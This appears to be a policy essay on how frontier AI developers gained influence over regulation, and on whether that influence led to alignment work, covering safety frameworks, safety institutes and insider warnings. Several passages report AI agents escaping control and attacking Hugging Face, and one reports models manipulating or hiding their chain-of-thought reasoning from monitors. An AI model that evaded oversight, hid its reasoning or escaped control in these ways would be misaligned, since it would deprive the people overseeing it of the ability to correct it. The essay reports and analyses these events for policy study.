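| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Open-weight | Same day, but only in China | Access | No binding rule | American rivals, who gained a new argument |
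| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Limited | Came before the announcement | Drafting | Misuse (cyberattacks) | Leading developers, who avoided a licence |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Public | Already had access | None; an export ban followed | Misuse (cyberattacks) | Rivals whose models stayed on sale |
| Grok's image tool, 2025–26 | Public | Already had access | None | Misuse (sexual images) | People shown in the images |
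| Escaped AI agents, 2026 | Failures during tests | Already had access | Drafting, by Meta's chief executive | Loss of control, mainly through hacking | The companies that signed the Accord |

In most of these cases the developer had access before the release, so the release can't have caused it. ChatGPT is the clearest exception. None of the cases provides good evidence that a release gave its developer outcome influence, the power to make a rule pass or fail.

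The Mythos entry is the most open to dispute. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that the model did very little to change the administration's overall approach, because most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. Mythos could still have influenced the order's wording.

### Attention and evidence

Customers try a product, journalists write about it, and legislators then want to hear from its developer. This happened for OpenAI in 2023, when House members came to a dinner to watch Altman use a chatbot that many of their constituents already knew. DeepSeek's R1 also attracted customers and press coverage, but officials in Washington heard about it mainly from DeepSeek's American competitors.

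A release can also let outsiders use the model and confirm what it can do, so that officials can act on those findings without having to trust the developer. Software maintainers provided this kind of evidence for Anthropic's warning when they repaired the flaws Mythos had found.

With Fable 5, outside evidence worked against Anthropic. Officials had a report from Amazon's researchers, but Anthropic disputed what it meant. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos*, the company described the reported technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked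 group had accessed Mythos. If true, the dispute over the technique may not have been decisive.

### Knowledge and dependence

Some influence comes from knowledge that only the developer has. A company tests its model in ways outsiders can't and tells officials what it found, and the officials write a rule based on those tests. The biological clauses in Biden's order are the best example. In California, Anthropic's experience of running its own safety policy helped it win amendments to SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed the bill for largely unrelated reasons.

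A developer can also keep what it knows to itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. An explanation would have helped researchers, but it was not in the company's interest.

Dependence takes longer to build. An agency adopts a model, its staff come to rely on it, and officials become reluctant to offend the supplier. Federal agencies scrambled to get Mythos after April 2026, according to CSIS, and PPC Land reported that on 1 June the European Commission confirmed a deal for access.

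But the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic while Claude was running on its classified networks, so its dependence on Claude did not protect the company. That dependence may even have made officials more suspicious. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a national security memorandum, released by the administration on 5 June, that directed agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable an AI system their staff depended on, or change it substantially without federal approval.

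### Users and national rivalry

A developer gains allies when other businesses build on its model, because restricting the model would hurt them too. This helped Moonshot in July 2026, when American companies campaigned against restrictions on open weights. Anthropic's customers gave it no comparable protection in June. Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, 2026), but the ban still lasted nearly three weeks.

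National rivalry helps a developer when officials believe that strict rules would make their country lose its lead or stop it from catching up. Mistral benefited when France and Germany argued that the AI Act would harm European companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country becomes secure by dismantling safety oversight so that it can dominate AI. He argues that the security risks are real but require stronger regulation.

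Officials can also accept that there is a race and still reject a developer's advice on how to win it. After R1, Amodei asked for tighter limits on chip exports to China. By June 2026 the administration was willing to loosen them. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, called it "baffling" to do so while keeping Anthropic's models from allied governments, according to Hendrix.

### When a release brings control

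The export ban shows that a release can increase a government's power over the developer. Two days after Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, the ban subjected Anthropic to the kind of blocking power it had asked for, but without the legal procedures it wanted.

Hendrix quotes two critics who thought Anthropic had helped bring this about. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, wrote that the company had kept inviting far-reaching controls, but still considered the ban a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

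The ban also worried developers who had issued no such warnings. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the government would not use this kind of leverage. Hoefer worries that officials were making policy through an unpublished letter. Each such decision becomes a precedent, and the precedents can add up to a regulatory system that nobody has proposed or opened to public comment.

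Anthropic had avoided this while it kept Mythos Preview from the public, but its restraint gave opponents of regulation an argument. According to the Lexington Institute's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI*, David Sacks said that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist," because Anthropic and others were already holding such models back. Officials may conclude that a developer's caution makes binding rules unnecessary, even if the developer hoped it would lead to them.

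### What counts as capture

Researchers who study business influence on AI policy often ask whether it amounts to regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts influence as capture only if it causes a policy to go against the public interest, so a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The participants included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, Britain and the EU. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

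| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, and they mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the usual complaint about Altman's licensing proposal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, although large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

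One interviewee suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because complying costs it little and its competitors must then catch up. California's SB 53 fits this description well.

These interviews record informed opinion, not measured influence, and they predate any enforcement of rules on general-purpose AI in the places studied. Prompting interviewees with a list may also have affected which channels they mentioned. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about whether a particular policy was against the public interest.

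### Safety as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work to resist oversight. They adapt legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between technology that helps a company avoid a law and efforts to change the law. They count open models, safety tests and alignment techniques among the efforts to change the law.

Companies first present their safety tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, then describe the science of testing as too new for detailed legislation. Governments and universities respond by funding more research on tests, which makes the voluntary system look more credible. Yew and Judge cite Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which he called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

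Alignment techniques can have a similar effect if officials mistake them for guarantees. Yew and Judge report that a European Parliament document said Anthropic's Constitutional AI training method "ensures" that a model follows its written principles. They worry that such claims could be accepted in place of human oversight, and that automating safety work could make it harder to tell who is liable when something goes wrong.

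Yew and Judge do not claim that these methods are useless or that companies developed them in bad faith. Because they analyzed documents, they can show how an argument could delay regulation, but not that it did. Two years after the 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for mandatory testing, which is partial evidence that the letter was not a delaying tactic. Casper and colleagues would reply that lawmakers needn't have waited. They argue that when evidence is scarce, governments should start with rules that produce more of it, such as reporting duties.

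The request for special treatment of open models was already familiar when France took it up, which also affects how much credit Mistral's release deserves. Google had asked the EU in 2021, two years before Mistral existed, to exclude open-source software from the AI Act because of its importance to innovation.

People who want less regulation worry about capture too. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to influence the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that governments should mostly rely on general laws and the courts. Evidence that developers influence policy therefore does not settle whether there should be more or fewer AI rules.

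### What companies put in writing

If developers' influence rests on information, it might show up in the public comments that US agencies invite on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The study used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of organisation, adjusting for comment length.

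Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation. Trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Of all the citations commenters made to their own work, 55% came from 38 commenters, ten of which were businesses.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. This does not rule out influence through other channels, since the most valuable information in 2023 and 2026 reached officials in private briefings. A developer that describes unpublished tests of its own model may have nothing to cite, and the study's business category includes many companies that do not develop AI.

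The study did not measure whether the comments changed any rule, but Tran and colleagues discuss research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In that research, about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text, so even an official acknowledgement is weak evidence that a comment influenced the drafting.

### Size, money and the party in power

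A large company can influence policy without releasing anything, as Zuckerberg did with the White House Accord. Size also makes releases possible. By June 2026 investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to The Indian Express, and few smaller companies could have trained Mythos. Lobbying explains less of the early access, because OpenAI and Anthropic both spent modest sums on it until after their first successes in Washington.

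The party in power affected how binding the rules were. Biden required developers to report their test results, while Trump made a similar review voluntary. But Republicans disagreed among themselves. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that days before the cancelled signing in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement urged him to make testing mandatory.

They lost to Sacks, who had better personal access. A source told Axios that Sacks, who had left the White House by then, secured the voluntary framework and the shorter review period while others pushed for mandatory testing (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

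### Which cases can be compared

A few pairs of cases have enough in common to help separate these explanations.

| Pair | What stayed much the same | What differed | What it suggests | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Congress, 2021 and 2023 | Developer, president, private demonstrations | ChatGPT's public release | Public use makes demonstrations more persuasive | A chatbot is more relevant to legislators than an image generator |
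| Anthropic in March and April 2026 | Developer, president, approximate size | Mythos Preview | A dangerous capability can restore lost access | Officials also wanted to use the model |
| Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | Developer, president, class of model | Limited or public release | Public release can cost a developer influence | Amazon reported a flaw in the safeguards |
| Mistral and Aleph Alpha, 2023 | Law, period, support from a national government | Popularity of the company's open models | National backing matters more than popularity | The two governments may have had other motives |
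| Biden's order and Trump's | Government review of frontier models | President and party | The president decides how binding a review is | The danger and the lobbying had also changed |

The change in Anthropic's position between March and April 2026 is the most informative comparison. The company did not become much larger or richer in a month, and Trump was president throughout, so Mythos is the best explanation for the White House meeting. Another developer might have built such a model if Anthropic had not, since OpenAI soon offered selected organisations one with similar cyber capabilities, according to CSIS. OpenAI's Altman also met White House officials and lawmakers in Washington the day after Trump signed the June order, the Miami Herald reported.

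Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of capability, form of release, company size, personal connections, party and the type of danger, because several of these usually changed at once. The cases also influenced each other. Officials who read about Mythos in 2026 had spent three years hearing about ChatGPT, and might have paid little attention to the same announcement in 2019.

These cases are also well known because policy activity followed them. Developers have released many other models that no minister discussed, so the table can't show how often a release leads to influence. A better study would cover every major release over several years, including those officials ignored, and compare officials' diaries and successive drafts of rules before and after each one.

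## Whether influence led to work on alignment

People who defend building leading AI expect the resulting influence, such as meetings with presidents and clauses in executive orders, to produce serious work on alignment, both inside the companies and in governments. What a company or government gives up for that work is better evidence of its seriousness than what it says. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a specific amount of computing power for alignment work.

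### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Seven weeks after Sam Altman's Senate testimony, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, would lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years and dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

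Alignment methods at the time relied on people judging a model's answers, which fails once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and run it on a very large scale. AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge alone. Other software would search the automated researcher for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose to check whether its methods caught them.

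Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company's Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for more computing power between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

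The pledge was vague enough that OpenAI could argue that it had kept its word. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the company would provide the computing power evenly over four years or mostly at the end. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and it expected many teams to contribute, so other teams' work might count. But the pledge covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which became a smaller part of its total as it bought more chips. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI was refusing the team computing power that it could spare more easily each year.

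Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Internal politics probably contributed too. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work, which left the team without anyone senior enough to argue for its share. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages worsened after that dispute, though another said they had existed from the start.

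The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI would emphasise testing the models it was developing over theoretical work on future ones. That is a defensible approach to safety research, but it differs from what the company had promised ten months earlier.

More safety researchers left that summer, and Fortune (2024) named eight, including the co-founder John Schulman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's readiness for AGI, learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve her team too. She testified to this in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

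It is hard to tell whether the balance has improved since. No frontier developer seems to publish regular figures for the staff or computing power it devotes to alignment, so the best number for OpenAI is still the size of a team it disbanded in 2024. Any new figure would also need a careful definition of alignment work, because training a model to follow instructions is also product development.

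### Safety frameworks and who copied them

A safety framework is a developer's published plan that sets out which model capabilities would be dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and which safeguards it must have before it continues. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

Many competitors did the same, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. Competition with Anthropic explains only part of this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already introduced the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic within eight months, but most of the others published only after governments had secured the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which four more companies joined later. Meta's framework, which Adler noted came 17 months after Anthropic's, appeared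 nine months after the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still published no framework, among them Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

More of the companies copied the form of Anthropic's policy than addressed loss of control. The table groups the twelve frameworks by the dangers METR found that they address.

| Coverage of loss of control | Developers |
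|---|---|
| Names misalignment or loss of control as a danger | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
| Covers related capabilities, such as AI that does AI research or copies itself | Amazon, Anthropic, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Lists neither among its main dangers | Cohere, G42, Meta, Nvidia |

A developer can identify the right danger in its framework and still commit to little. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize." The scandal over Grok's image tool began within weeks of METR's count.

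Eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a model's development. In the best known, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

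This is a serious problem for the race to the top. Amodei had expected rivals to follow Anthropic's restraint, but after more than two years the company cited their lack of restraint as a reason to relax its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with provisions for outside review. Anthropic (2026) said the new measures improve transparency and accountability. They may give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but a risk report does not stop a training run. METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions of the policy since February.

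OpenAI had already given itself similar flexibility. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* pointed out that OpenAI's 2025 framework says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A harder case came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. With suitable tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful use. The release was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards at that level and lets OpenAI judge whether they are good enough.

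### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The institutes allowed both governments to test frontier models as well as issue statements. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model, so they still depended on developers' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give the American institute access to their models.

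Britain and the United States both later removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security. That June the American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and guard against burdensome regulation of American companies abroad. OpenAI had supported a bill to give the American institute congressional backing, but no such law was in place to protect its original mission.

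The British institute kept working on alignment under its new name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with contributions from Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, among others. The sum is tiny compared with a frontier developer's budget, but it pays specifically for alignment research. Anthropic's contribution is an example of the cooperation between developers and governments on alignment that supporters of building leading AI hope for.

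American officials became interested in Britain's approach again in 2026. A report quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described plans for a formal review of new models. The review might resemble one that Britain was developing, in which several government bodies check that models meet safety standards. The June executive order fell well short of such a review.

### Loss of control in law

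Loss of control has entered several official texts since 2023, though few of them bind anyone.

| Text | Wording on loss of control | What developers do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Models that evade human control through deception | Report test results | Binding until Trump revoked it in 2025 |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | One of four risks that signatories must always assess | Set risk levels, test models and reduce the risk | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
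| California's SB 53, 2025 | Models that evade their developer, or deceive it to get around monitoring | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | Binding |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | None | Submit models for review of cyber capabilities | Voluntary |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Monitoring of alignment around cyber, biological and chemical threats | Set up controls and hire an outside auditor | Voluntary |

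The EU code is the most demanding of these on loss of control, which it treats as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. According to the passage METR quotes, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must base these levels on what a model can do (its capabilities) and "may additionally" consider what it tends to do (its propensities). Alignment is largely a matter of propensities, so the code makes the most relevant measure optional. Its drafters had little choice, because researchers have much better tests for whether a model can break into a computer than for whether it would do so unobserved.

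The company frameworks helped shape these laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The claim is strongest for SB 53, which requires each large developer to have such a framework. It is weaker for the AI Act, because negotiators agreed on the text less than three months after Anthropic published the first framework. The Act's code of practice came later and resembles the frameworks more closely than the Act does.

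Critics of this approach object that when legislators turn company policies into law, they start from an outline of what the companies would like the law to contain. Anthropic illustrated the problem when it gave up its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law requires a company to publish and justify a major change to its framework, but it sets no minimum standard for the new version.

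### Warnings from inside the companies

Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) draws this conclusion from two technical problems.

Developers can train a model by rewarding behaviour that fits written principles, which works well on average but can fail in unfamiliar situations. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people, but the attack itself violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Developers can also use carefully chosen texts to give a model a generally good character. But if they then train it hard on difficult goals, the model can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to suit those goals.

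Developers also need to monitor models, because nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave in new situations. OpenAI's main method is chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or penalise those steps, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything in them. Pachocki reported that this monitoring was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything out.

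Pachocki asked for safety standards that developers would have to meet before continuing, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until those standards were in place. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Pachocki directs OpenAI's research towards AI that improves AI because he considers it the only way to stay at the frontier, although he does not think speeding up such research is the right choice for the field as a whole.

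Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." In the posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed it, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

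Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." He considered the risk from present models low, but feared much stronger systems that emerge when AI improves itself. Hubinger is well placed to know whether his employer has a plan, and he had no obvious commercial reason to admit that it lacks one. His probability estimate, however, is a personal judgement that nobody has a method for checking.

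Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown that same Tuesday. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. The companies had the access they wanted, including Amodei's April meeting with Bessent, but the administration refused a slowdown, the request that mattered most for alignment.

Bessent's answer did not address everything the developers had asked for. Pachocki wanted governments to prioritize international coordination, which would treat China's willingness to slow down as open to negotiation. Mandatory safety standards would also not require a company that met them to pause. But Bessent's reasoning closely resembled the developers' own. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because its competitors would not, so it could not easily fault a government for applying the same logic to China.

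### Whether profit defeats safety at the frontier

The pessimistic explanation is that frontier developers depend on investors and large technology companies for money and chips. If a developer holds back a valuable model for safety reasons, these backers can move their support to a rival, and researchers will follow. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore behave much like a company that cares only about profit, whatever its founders believe.

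OpenAI is the best evidence for this. Its founders put a nonprofit board in charge, and Natasha McCauley, a former member, testified that she had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors. But the staff rebelled when the board dismissed Altman, and after his return McCauley and other directors left. Campbell testified that the company came to focus less on research and more on products while she was there, according to The Mendocino Voice. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team fits this pattern.

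Developers also have motives other than profit. Coxon's account of Anthropic is about conviction, and people who believe only they can be trusted with superintelligence would race to build it even if they expected to earn nothing. Anthropic also risked its Pentagon contract rather than lift its limits on military use. OpenAI's most costly acts of restraint have been its pauses in development and its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and its continued appeal to investors suggests they will tolerate some delay. But OpenAI acted after its models had broken out, when continuing would also have been commercially risky.

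The argument from profit also applies less to technical research than to policy. A company gains from a model that does what its users want, so it has reason to pay for much alignment research. It has less reason to support a law that might keep the model off the market. It is more likely to neglect safety research that doesn't help sales, such as work on problems that will appear only in future systems. OpenAI had assigned this work to its Superalignment team.

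Defenders of safety-minded developers reply that some research and norms would not exist without them. Pachocki argues that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. One of his two examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers like those they prefer. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of this method in 2017, when OpenAI had no commercial product. The method later helped make ChatGPT a success. This example supports the case for well-funded safety research better than the case for releasing leading models.

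Chain-of-thought monitoring, the other example, did depend on frontier systems, because OpenAI built the first widely used reasoning models. When it released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the model's reasoning from users. Pachocki writes that the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to make it presentable, which could have taught the model to conceal its thoughts. An academic could only have recommended this, because the developer controlled the product. A secondary purpose was to prevent competitors from training their own models on the reasoning, so hiding it served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest. Not every developer adopted the practice, and DeepSeek showed users R1's reasoning four months later.

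METR could propose safety frameworks without having a product, but a frontier developer had to adopt one before governments could ask the rest of the industry to follow. Anthropic did so early, and laws such as SB 53 would probably have taken longer to write without its example. Anthropic later abandoned its promise to stop, the part of that example that would have required the largest sacrifice. The short training delay it offered in November 2026 was a smaller sacrifice.
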